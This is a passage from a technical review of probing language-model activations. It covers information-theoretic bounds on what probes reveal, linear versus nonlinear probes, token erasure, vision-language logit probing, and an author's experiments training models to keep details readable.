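$H(T)$ is the entropy of $T$, the uncertainty about it before $h$ is known. $H(T \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after making perfect use of $h$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If $T$ is one of twenty equally likely names, $H(T)$ is $\ln 20$, or 3.00 nats. An activation that fully determines the name has 3.00 nats of mutual information with it, and an unrelated activation has none.

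Let $X$ be the text up to the read point. The data-processing inequality is

$$I(T;h) \le I(T;X).$$

The model computes $h$ from $X$, so $h$ adds no information about $T$ once $X$ is known, and $I(T;X,h) = I(T;X)$. Together, $X$ and $h$ give at least as much information about $T$ as $h$ alone, so $I(T;X,h) \ge I(T;h)$. Therefore $I(T;h) \le I(T;X)$.

The right-hand side of the inequality is zero for the activity in Dingeto's stories, which comes after the read point, but it is the full 3.00 nats for the name, because the text contains the name. The inequality therefore rules out nothing for the details that a ceiling is supposed to measure. Information at a single position can also grow from layer to layer, because attention can bring in a name from an earlier position, although the information in the vectors at all positions taken together cannot.

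The inequality is more useful when applied to the probe's guess $\hat{y}$. The probe computes $\hat{y}$ from $h$, so $I(T;\hat{y}) \le I(T;h)$. A probe score therefore gives a lower bound on how much information the activation contains about the name.

### What an accuracy of 10.7 percent guarantees

Fano's inequality converts accuracy into information. If a probe chooses among $M$ equally likely answers and is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, then

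$$I(T;\hat{y}) \ge \ln M - H_b(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ln(M-1), \qquad H_b(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

Together, the two subtracted terms are the most uncertainty that can remain once the guess is known. The first covers whether the guess is right, and the second covers which of the other $M-1$ answers is true if it is wrong. With 20 names and an error rate of 0.893, the lower bound is 3.00 − 0.34 − 2.63, or about 0.03 nats out of 3.00.

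Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the information. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) show in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* that the guess contains exactly that minimum only if the error rate is the same for every guess and all wrong answers are equally likely. Even then, the activation may contain more information than the guess reveals. The probe from the previous section that could narrow 20 names to nine is right 11 percent of the time, so Fano's inequality again guarantees about 0.03 nats, although the activation it reads contains at least 0.80 nats.

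A high score guarantees much more information. Karim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign a word to a key, followed by filler text and a competing assignment, and looked at the cases where the model answered with the wrong word. A linear probe on the last layer still found the right word in 74 percent of these cases, against about 2 percent by chance. With roughly 50 equally likely words, this means the activations carry at least 2.3 of the 3.9 nats needed to identify the right word. That lower bound is enough to show that the model had information it failed to use.

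A probe's score gives an upper bound on the information in an activation only if we assume that no reader of any kind could beat the probe. Under that assumption, an inequality in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* implies that, at an accuracy of 10.7 percent, the activation holds at most $\ln(20 \times 0.107)$, or 0.76 nats, of information about the name. This is a quarter of the full 3.00 nats, and the activation could hold it in the form of a shortlist. Without the assumption, the upper bound is 3.00 nats.

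Some of the slack comes from counting right answers, and researchers can avoid that part by using the probe's probabilities. If the probe assigns probability $q(t \mid h)$ to each answer, its average loss on held-out data is the cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid h)$, and

$$I(T;h) = H(T) - H_q(T \mid h) + \text{(average divergence of } q \text{ from the true probabilities)}.$$

The last term can't be negative, so $H(T) - H_q(T \mid h)$ is another lower bound. For a probe that assigns probability 1/9 to each name on a nine-name shortlist, this bound equals the full 0.80 nats.

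Nobody can measure the divergence term directly, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* contains a case where it can't be zero. Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT, an early transformer, for parts of speech in 11 languages. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. BERT's vector for a word in context should determine which word it is, so it can't contain less about the part of speech than a fixed vector for that word does. But in six languages the probes found less in BERT's vectors than in the fixed ones. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT's vectors and 0.23 with fixed ones, so the BERT probe missed at least 0.13 bits. That is small compared with the 3.03 bits of uncertainty without either vector, but the probes were strong and the task was easy.

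### Complete information and a score of zero

A probe can also miss everything. Suppose an activation stores two independent random bits, $a$ and $b$, in separate coordinates, and the target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The activation determines the target completely. A linear probe computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. When $a$ is 1, the target is 1 half the time, and the same is true when $a$ is 0, so $a$ alone is no help. Neither is $b$. The best fit sets both weights to zero and predicts 0.5 every time, which gives an $R^2$ of 0 and the cross-entropy of a coin flip. (A threshold set by hand, answering 1 whenever $a + b > 0.5$, gets three of the four cases right, but least squares and logistic regression both prefer the constant.)

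One hidden layer with two units solves the problem exactly:

$$a \oplus b = \max(0,\, a+b) - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1).$$

Something close to this happened with the Othello model that Li and colleagues trained. A disc's color is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is and which player that is. This would explain why linear probes read "mine or theirs" almost perfectly but did worse on "black or white" than nonlinear probes. Someone who tried only the linear black-or-white probe would have reported a low ceiling for information that the model stores almost perfectly.

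A ceiling measured with linear probes therefore limits only linear probes, even when the probes are new and well trained. Dingeto trained small models to move their activations toward reconstructions of those activations, and names and other details became harder to read. Freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, so Dingeto concludes that the information is gone and not merely rotated out of the old probes' reach. Fresh probes do rule out a rotation, because a new linear probe can absorb any invertible linear change in the activations, but they don't rule out a nonlinear change. The conclusion may still be right, but the evidence for it comes more from how the training works, since it removes whatever the reconstruction leaves out, than from the probe scores.

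### Three proposals for what to measure

Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should estimate mutual information. Every probe gives a lower bound on it, so the best probe is the one that scores highest, however complex it is. They treat a low score from a linear probe as just a loose bound and recommend training a stronger probe.

Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their proposal. If no two texts produce the same activation, the activation contains everything the text does, and a lookup table could in principle recover the text from it. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. They treat the assumption as mild, though they ignore the limited precision of real numbers in a computer. A later injectivity theorem, discussed below with stronger decoders, supports the assumption for transformers. Pimentel and colleagues accept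 the consequence and end by recommending that the field work out how to measure ease of extraction.

One answer already existed. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of readers $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear probes:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f[h](T)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h).$$

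Here $f[h](T)$ is the probability that reader $f$ assigns to the true answer given $h$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any reader in the class can reach. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the $R^2$ of linear regression times the variance of the target. In the exclusive-or example, the usable information is zero for linear probes and one bit for probes with a hidden layer.

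Usable information, or V-information, can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information as its plain text with anything one might want to predict, because unlimited computation could recover the plain text, but a realistic reader can use the message only after it is decrypted. A network's layers can also make information more usable, which explains how a linear probe can score higher at layer 10 than at layer 2 although no new text has come in. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any.

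On this view, a low linear score is a valid measurement of linearly usable information, as long as the researcher names the probe class. This view also makes a genuine ceiling possible. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information from a sample is close to the true value if the class is simple enough. For linear regression with bounded data and weights, the error shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples. Mutual information has no comparably reliable estimator for long vectors. A probe's training score is usually above the best score its class can reach, and its held-out score is usually below it. If the two scores are far apart, the researcher doesn't yet know the ceiling even for that class.

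Voita and Titov propose description length instead, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*: the bits that Alice needs to send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations, with the cost of the probe included. They compute it in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, and less for weights that need little precision. The online code avoids sending any weights. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe, both of them train the same probe on those labels, she uses it to send the next batch, and they repeat this until Bob has everything:

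$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)}.$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ the number of batches, $n_1$ the number of labels in the first batch and $B_j$ the set of examples in batch $j$. $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all batches before $j$ gives to the correct label $y_i$. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

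Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the part-of-speech task and Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The table gives accuracies in percent and variational code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

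At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but the code for them is much longer. Of the 10 probe designs tested at that layer, 8 were more accurate on the random tags, but the code for them was shorter in none. Because random tags test word recognition, their code length also measures input detail. By this measure, identifying a word takes more than twice as many bits at layer 2 as at layer 0, while accuracy falls by only 7 points.

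Voita and Titov would presumably respond to a low linear score for names by asking how complex a probe must be to score better. If a small network shortens the code a lot, the activations contain the names in a form that is only slightly harder to read. If only a huge network does well, and its weights take up most of the message, the activations have little regular structure for names. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this method, but the method shares I_V's main limitation, because linear probes alone would give a long code for the exclusive-or. The code for names can also be long simply because there are many names and the probe has to learn each one separately.

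### Should probes be simple?

A powerful probe may learn the task itself, which is a reasonable worry for grammar but much less of one for names. If a probe picks out Mia in held-out stories more often than the floor allows, it must have got the name from the activation, however much computation it needed, because computation cannot add information about which name the story used. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right to want the strongest probe available when the question is whether the activation contains a detail.

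A linear probe is too strict a test even of what the model could readily use, and a probe with one hidden layer is fairer. A better argument for linear probes is that attention heads and feed-forward layers both start by taking weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, so later layers can most easily use information that is linearly readable. But a feed-forward layer then applies a nonlinear function and takes weighted sums again. It is therefore a network with one hidden layer, and can compute an exclusive-or in a single step.

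Restricting the probe also doesn't guarantee that a high score reflects something the model learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through an untrained network. Once that network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. They also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the network's output from the two numbers. In a network of 1,024 units, the numbers explained about 20 percent of the variation in the output without training and 99 percent after training with a penalty on large weights, although the ordinary probe score was close to 1 in both cases. So a high linear probe score shows that the information is present, but not that it accounts for most of the variation in the network's output. Two smoothly varying numbers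 are easy to recover, though, so this result gives no reason to expect that a linear probe could read thousands of names from random features.

The main practical drawback of stronger probes is that they need more data, and with too little they can do worse than linear ones, so it makes sense to try both. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used both to predict which of an AI agent's tool calls depend on earlier ones. A network with two hidden layers reached an AUC of 0.866 and the linear probe 0.869. The linear probe is therefore unlikely to have missed much information stored in a simple nonlinear code like exclusive-or, though this result can't rule out a code that neither probe can learn. For the 6 percent ceiling on Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest trained reader that Dingeto compared with the ridge probe was the NLA's own reconstructor,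 which did no better. But the reconstructor was trained to rebuild vectors from text, not to identify names, so this is weaker evidence than a failed nonlinear probe would be.

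## Probe measurements across layers and positions

The 6 percent ceiling comes from Dingeto's tests of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. This NLA's verbalizer reads layer 20. Dingeto ran web text through the model and fitted ridge probes to its activations, some to recover specifics and others to recover gist:

| Target | Activations the probe reads | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
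| Specifics | one position | about 6% |
| Gist | one position | about 18% |
| Gist | average over positions | up to about 50% |

The score for specifics was the same from layer 16 to layer 27 and at every position in the text leading up to the read point. The NLA's reconstructor did no better than the ridge probes. The repaired control, which used mismatched documents, scored exactly at chance.

Dingeto infers that the details the verbalizer gets wrong are "largely absent" from the activation, which would make this a storage gap. The measurement makes it likely that an ordinary linear probe recovers few specifics from a single activation vector in this model. But the result comes from one model in a single-author paper, and the published description omits several details that affect how to interpret the 6 percent score.

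### What the 6 percent could mean

Dingeto doesn't state which details counted as specifics, how many texts the probes trained on, or which formula corrected the scores. A corrected score of 6 percent could come from an accuracy of 10.7 percent on 20 equally likely names, or from an AUC of 0.53 for predicting whether a given name occurs in the text.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how much such measures can differ, even for individual words at the same layer of the same model. It probed layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Before any training meant to make words easier to read, probes predicted whether particular common words had occurred in the recent text with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.80, or 54 to 60 percent after correction for chance. Probes that had to pick which of 64 common words stood eight positions back were right 11.5 percent of the time, or about 10 percent after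 correction (less if some of the words are more frequent than others). A different definition of a "specific" might also have given a figure several times as high on Qwen.

Rare names raise another problem. If a ridge probe has a separate output for each word, it can't predict a name that occurs only in the test set, even if the activation encodes the name perfectly, because it was trained on no positive examples of it. A probe can avoid this by predicting the word's embedding and then finding the word whose embedding is closest, since words missing from the training texts also have embeddings. Two of the token-identity studies described below use this method. Dingeto doesn't say which kind of probe produced the 6 percent. If it had one output per word, part of the low score would come from the choice of training documents rather than from what the activation encodes.

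The 50 percent score for gist comes from an average over many positions, and Dingeto gives no averaged score for specifics, so comparing it with the 6 percent for specifics is unfair. The averaged score for specifics could be much higher. A name may be easy to read at the position where it occurs, and averaging 100 activations would weaken that signal a hundredfold without removing it. The verbalizer reads only one position, so it should be judged by the single-position scores, which show a threefold gap between gist and specifics. Measuring how much detail the model keeps anywhere in its activations would require the averaged score for specifics.

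It is also unclear why averaging helps gist so much. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) found that on four classification tasks, linear probes at each of four layers became more accurate as they read later positions, and averaging over positions did no better than using the last one alone. The paper attributes this to causal attention, which has already brought information from all earlier tokens into the last position, while an average mixes in early positions that contain less.

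Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) reported a result closer to Dingeto's in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that shared many of its words but meant something else. Averaged activations generally placed the paraphrase closer more often than last-token activations did, although the advantage was small on one of the two datasets. Perhaps the last position of a short text sums it up fairly well, while an arbitrary position in a web page mostly encodes what is needed for the next few words. Another, simpler reason may be that an average over a whole passage includes later text, which an activation partway through has no access to.

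### The details that the verbalizer missed

The ridge probe's top-50 score of 4.7 percent, for 316 details that the verbalizer had got wrong, comes from Dingeto's comparison of two readers at several layers. Each correct value was a single token. The ridge probe was trained and tested on different documents. The other reader, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate activation, as though no layers remained, and ranks tokens by how strongly the activation already favors them as the next token.

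| Layer | Logit lens: correct token in top 50 | Ridge probe: correct token in top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% (0 of 316) | 5.4% (17) |
| 21 (read layer) | 0.6% (2) | 4.7% (15) |
| 24 | 3.5% (11) | 4.4% (14) |
| 26 | 7.3% (23) | 5.1% (16) |
| 27 | 10.1% (32) | 6.0% (19) |

The table numbers the embeddings 0, so it lists the verbalizer's layer 20 as 21. The vector at 27 has one more layer to pass through.

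The ridge probe's results are flat, ranging from 14 to 19 hits, which sampling noise alone could explain. The logit lens rises from 2 hits to 32, an increase far too large to be noise. Dingeto describes this as a seventeenfold increase, but that ratio depends heavily on the starting count of only two hits.

The ridge probe and the logit lens give different results because they measure different things. The ridge probe is trained to recover what is in the text, wherever it occurred. The logit lens finds a word only if the activation promotes it as the next token, and activations in late layers increasingly promote words the model is about to predict. A name from earlier in a passage is often a plausible next word, so its logit-lens rank can improve in late layers even if the ridge probe recovers it no more easily.

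Some of those 32 hits may be guesses from context, since "Seoul" is a likely next word in many sentences about Korea. Dingeto doesn't report how many hits occur when the missed word is blanked out of the passages.

Dingeto concludes that reading later layers helps only somewhat, because neither reader recovers more than about 10 percent of the missed values at any layer. Together, though, the two readers could have recovered between 32 and 51 of the 316 missed values at layer 27 (10 to 16 percent), depending on how much their hits overlap.

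The logit lens result, which is why Dingeto limits the ceiling to one family of readers, also raises doubts about the ridge probe as a measure of what linear readers can do. For a token $v$, the logit lens computes

$$\text{score}_v(h) = \frac{u_v \cdot (\gamma \odot h)}{\text{rms}(h)},$$

where $u_v$ is the token's row in the output matrix, $\gamma$ is a fixed list of scaling factors that multiplies $h$ number by number, and $\text{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the activation. The division is the same for every token, so it can't change their order. The numerator is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, which is what a linear probe computes. The output matrix is therefore a linear reader that found 32 of the missed values at layer 27, where the ridge probe found 19. A gap of 13 hits is not quite conclusive with 316 cases, but it suggests that the ridge probe had not reached the ceiling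 for linear readers. That would hardly be surprising, since the output matrix learned from vastly more text than any probe does. At layer 20 the output matrix is no help, and a linear probe with more training data might do better there too.

The 316 values also come only from claims that the verbalizer got wrong, and it probably gets more names wrong when the activation encodes them weakly. They are therefore useful for investigating the verbalizer's errors, but a poor basis for estimating how much detail activations usually hold. Running the same test on details that the verbalizer got right would help with that estimate. The restriction to single tokens also excludes unusual names such as Grizzell, which the tokenizer splits into pieces.

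### Storing the past and predicting the next token

Each activation in a language model stores context for later positions and helps predict the next token. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, measured how these two functions interfere. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, Kim fitted linear probes at each layer to identify the previous token. The average loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 nats at layer 12, so the geometric mean probability given to the correct token fell from about 12 percent to 2 percent.

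Kim then trained models with separate stacks of layers for storage and prediction. In one version with 12 layers per stack, the previous token was still readable at the last layer of the storage stack, where the probe's loss was 2.03 nats. In the prediction stack, that loss rose from 3.44 nats at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the next token became easier to read. Even at the last layer of the storage stacks, probes for the next token did only about as well as a simple table of which token tends to follow which. So the previous token fades where the vector has to become a prediction, not merely because an activation has passed through many layers.

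This fits the rising logit lens scores on Qwen. It fits the ridge scores less well, because they don't fall in the late layers. But those scores have little room to fall, and Dingeto's table stops one layer before the end. Kim's ordinary transformer is small, with 92 million non-embedding parameters, so the change may come at a different depth in Qwen.

### Token identity and token erasure

The token at a position should be the easiest detail to read from the activation there, because the residual stream starts as that token's embedding. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how far through BERT's layers the token stays readable. They used 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens each. They trained a linear map to recover the input vector at each position from its activation, then found the closest input vector in the same example. This identified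 the right token 93 percent of the time at the last of BERT's 12 layers.

This test was fairly easy because the map had to distinguish a token from only about 57 others, while a probe for arbitrary words would have to choose from tens of thousands. BERT's input vectors also encode the token's position, so a map that recovered only the position could still find the right token. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because earlier research had found that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3. Tokens one to three positions away were much harder to recover, and recovery got worse with distance and depth.

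Brunner and colleagues also estimated how much each input token influences each activation by measuring how sensitive the activation is to small changes in the input. A token typically accounted for 30.6 percent of the influence on its own activation after the first layer and 10.7 percent after the last, yet the linear map could still identify the token in most cases after the last layer. A detail can therefore be readable from an activation even when most of the influence on that activation comes from other tokens, so an activation that mostly reflects gist is weak evidence that a name is missing from it.

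Unlike a typical language model, BERT was trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, so its last layer has to produce the word at the current position. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compared a model trained this way with one trained to translate and one trained to predict the next token, using 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words. The activations for "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed together across the layers of the translation and next-token models, but became distinct again in the fill-in-the-blank model. The 93 percent for BERT is therefore probably too high an estimate for models such as Qwen.

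Newer models show a less orderly pattern. Rizwan and colleagues probed for the current token at every layer of several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with the whole vocabulary as options. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, rose somewhat after that, and fell again near the output. Performance on several tests of meaning, including classification and retrieval, also dipped around the middle, so the activations had not simply replaced information about words with information about meaning. Dingeto's measurements of specifics start just past the middle of Qwen, so they leave out the early layers, where word-level detail should be easiest to read.

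In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained separate linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, each of the three before it, and the next one. They thought the activation at "Wars" in "Star Wars" might also encode "Star", because earlier studies had found that models gather facts about a name at its last token.

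Feucht and colleagues found that at the last token of a name, both the current token and the ones before it became much harder for probes to read. The change came at around layer 10, about a third of the way through the models they tested. The test on Llama-2-7b used 5,063 prompts about named subjects, and the same thing happened at the ends of about 80,000 ordinary words that the tokenizer had split into pieces. Accuracy did not drop this sharply at other positions. When a name was a single token, the probes could identify the token before it almost every time. The names' tokens also appeared in the probes' training data about as often as other tokens, so too little training on them is unlikely to explain the drop.

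Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces a name's separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as a sentence that places Mount Passel in Antarctica, so it can't have lost the names entirely. It could have taken some of the information from earlier positions. If "Star" and "Wars" have merged into a single representation of the films, a probe for the separate tokens will score low even though the activation contains the name in a more useful form.

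However, the drop is not a reliable sign of this merging. Feucht and colleagues used the drop to search Wikipedia articles for sequences that the model treats as units. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9 percent of the sequences were split words or names, but for Llama-3-8b only 5 percent were. Many of the others were phrases such as "gold medalists", which might also count as units, but there is no independent list to check them against.

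The distance between a detail and the position where the probe reads therefore seems important, but Dingeto doesn't report it, which makes the flat 6 percent across positions hard to interpret. Judging by the token-identity studies, a probe should score far above 6 percent at the position of a name, while before the name it can only guess from context. The score may be flat because the probes mostly guess likely names from the topic, which would be possible at almost any position. In that case, even 6 percent overstates how much the activation retains about specifics. Alternatively, each score may average over many details, with too few nearby to raise it much, in which case 6 percent understates how well nearby details can be read. Sorting the existing results by distance would help distinguish these explanations.

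### Image details in activations and output scores

Vision-language models allow a cleaner test of whether an activation keeps details that the task doesn't require, because researchers can control everything in the picture. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three such models 2,400 computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects each, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then used linear probes to try to recover details of the scene from the activation that produces the answer, or from the logits, the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens.

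These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions where the correct answer was yes:

| Detail | Baseline | Activation at best layer | About 70 top logits | Top 2 logits ("yes" and "no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's color (accuracy) | 12% | 85% | 85% | 14% |
| Object's size (accuracy) | 50% | 89% | 81% | 56% |
| Object's place on a 3 × 3 grid (accuracy) | 11% | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.27 | 1.78 |

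The most informative result is for the number of other objects, which does not affect the answer. The probe's average error in predicting this number is 70 percent lower than the baseline's. One activation at one position therefore retains at least some detail that the model was not asked about, and the same is true of the other two models.

Fedzechkina and colleagues overstate the results when they describe the residual stream as an "oracle" that predicts, with near-ceiling accuracy, nearly everything about the scene except the object's place. For the colors, sizes, materials and shapes of the background objects, balanced accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B ranges from 65 to 87 percent against a chance level of 50, or from 30 to 74 percent after correcting for chance. Some of that accuracy may come from the object count. A scene with ten objects is more likely to contain a cube, or anything metal, than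 a scene with three, so a probe that reads only the number of objects would beat chance.

The questions also contain some of the details being probed. They always mention the object's shape, so the perfect scores for shape show only that the activation retains a word from the question. They often mention the color too. When Fedzechkina and colleagues scored mentioned and unmentioned attributes separately, the probes still read the unmentioned ones well above chance, though less accurately. On ordinary photographs, probes detected whether a person was present with a balanced accuracy of 93 or 94 percent when the question was about something else. But a person is already likely to be present if the question is about a skateboard, and the 50 percent baseline is not adjusted for this.

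These results weaken the idea that activations in later layers discard whatever the next token doesn't depend on. They are still compatible with a low ceiling for names in web text, because a probe that chooses among eight colors needs at most three bits, whereas names come from a list of many thousands and a page can contain dozens of them.

A probe can read almost nothing about the object's color from the logits for "yes" and "no", but with about 70 logits it does as well as with the best layer's activation. The probe uses the whole pattern of scores, so it can identify the color even when the right color word doesn't rank near the top. Even with only the 20 highest scores for each reply, which many commercial services provide, probes identified the color 37 to 48 percent of the time. Dingeto's logit lens test counts a detail as found only if the missed word itself ranks in the top 50,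 so a probe trained on the full set of logits might recover more than 10.1 percent.

The pattern across layers in Fedzechkina and colleagues' models is much the same as in Dingeto's table. Activations were most informative at intermediate layers and usually almost as informative at the last layer. Logits computed from intermediate layers were nearly always much worse than the final logits.

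## Experiments in which the stored content is known

A score of 6 percent on web text is hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows how much detail the activation should be expected to contain. In Dingeto's synthetic stories, a program sets which details appear, where, and whether they appear again later, so a researcher knows some of the right answers before training any probe.

### Retained, faded and impossible details

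Each story has five details, and the probe reads the activations at a fixed sentence. The name appears both before and after that sentence, so it is still useful to the model, and Dingeto calls it retained. The place and the object appear only before the sentence, so they count as faded. The activity and the ending appear only after it.

The vector can't contain any information about the activity or the ending, so any reader, however powerful, will guess each correctly one time in eight on average. With 400 test stories, random variation can move the measured accuracy by about 3 percentage points either way. Web text gives a less clean baseline, because a reader could often guess a later detail from the topic and score above chance even in a sound experiment.

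Dingeto doesn't give the scores for the three details before the read point in a single table. One detail, almost certainly the name, is fully decodable. The figures 0.21 and 0.27 appear to be accuracies for the faded details. Chance is 8.3 percent with 12 options, and correcting for it gives about 14 and 20 percent.

Another test gave a similar result. Dingeto counted how often a probe gave one answer more than 90 percent probability for the name, place and object in each of 400 stories. This happened in about 440 of the 1,200 cases (37 percent). If those included nearly all 400 names, the probes were confident about only around 40 of the 800 places and objects.

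The scores were quite different in a second set of stories, about a marketplace, in which a customer, a shop and an item come before the read point and a payment and an outcome come after it. The program uses two templates, and the read point moves with the length of the filler text. Details that were only partly decodable reached 55 to 72 percent, or roughly 50 to 70 percent after correction. The model had the same design as the first and predicted its stories equally well. Dingeto doesn't say whether the marketplace stories mention the shop or the item again, which could explain the difference. A ceiling measured on one kind of text may not hold for another, even when the models have the same architecture.

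### Why models keep details they don't need next

The story uses the name again, but the vector at the fixed sentence doesn't have to retain it, because attention heads at later positions could fetch it from where it first occurred, as in the lookback experiment. It is even stranger that probes can partly read the faded details, because the model has no further use for them.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a position might hold information that later positions use. In "pre-caching", the model learns to compute the information because it helps later predictions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, information that helps predict the next token also happens to help later predictions.

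Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace such information back to the training signal. They pick one activation and split the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}} .$$

The direct part comes from predicting the next token with that activation. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the activation through attention. The shared part affects the activation without passing through it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a computation is useful at position 30, the model will tend to carry it out at position 12 as well.

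Rofin and colleagues tested this on an Othello model, where only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes read those squares more accurately than the rest at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, but they read both kinds better than chance. For squares that don't affect the next legal moves, the direct part contributed nothing measurable, but the pre-cached and shared parts contributed enough for the model to learn those squares, though less reliably.

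The faded details in Dingeto's stories look like those squares. Knowing the place doesn't help predict a fixed sentence, but the same weights handle places at other positions and may leave a trace here. Dingeto didn't decompose the training signal, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a detail's score should depend both on whether that detail matters again and on how often similar details matter elsewhere in the training data. Names recur often in ordinary text, while an exact figure or date may appear only once, so an average over all "specifics" probably mixes retained details with faded ones.

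A model can also keep the meaning of an input while dropping its exact form. The clearest example with known content comes from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026). In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, they trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable spellings, and each part of a spelling is itself a symbol with several spellings. Only the symbol matters for what comes next. After training, replacing one spelling with another left the final-layer vector almost unchanged, while replacing the symbol changed it. A probe for the exact spelling would have had very little signal to detect there, although the model had processed the spelling correctly. A similarity close to 1 does not rule out a faint trace of the spelling.

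### Training a model to keep details readable

If a low score reflects what training rewarded, a different reward should raise it. Dingeto's method for this is called RECAP, for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It attaches linear probes, called heads, to the model during training. The heads and the model then learn together, by minimizing a combined loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{next}}(\theta) + w \, L_{\text{heads}}(\theta, \phi).$$

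Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the heads' weights. $L_{\text{next}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $L_{\text{heads}}$ is the heads' error in predicting the chosen details from the activation, and $w$ sets how much that error counts. Training an ordinary probe would change only $\phi$, but this training also changes $\theta$ to make the details easier to read.

Heads trained this way can't reliably show whether the training worked, because they and the model might have learned an encoding that only those heads can decode. Dingeto therefore discards the heads after training and fits new probes.

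Fresh probes read the name, the place and the object with 100 percent accuracy in all five runs on the stories, three on the original set and two on the marketplace. The test stories in the original set used combinations of details that the probes hadn't seen in training. Accuracy on the activity and the ending necessarily stayed at chance in every run. The model's next-token loss rose by 0.001 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a tenth of a percent.

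The vector therefore had room for the details that faded. Identifying one of the 20 × 12 × 12 = 2,880 combinations of name, place and object takes about 11.5 bits, which a vector of 256 numbers can easily hold. The ordinary model scored low on places because its training did not reward keeping them.

That argument doesn't carry over directly to web text, where there are many thousands of possible names. Dingeto's tests on Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768 numbers, partly extend it. Dingeto continued the model's training on 500 million tokens with heads at layer 6. Some heads predicted whether each of a set of common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and others predicted which word stood eight positions back. The correct answers came from the text itself, without manual labeling.

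| Words in the set | Errors on rare words weighted up | $w$ | Added next-token loss (nats) | Word presence, fresh-probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | No | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | No | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

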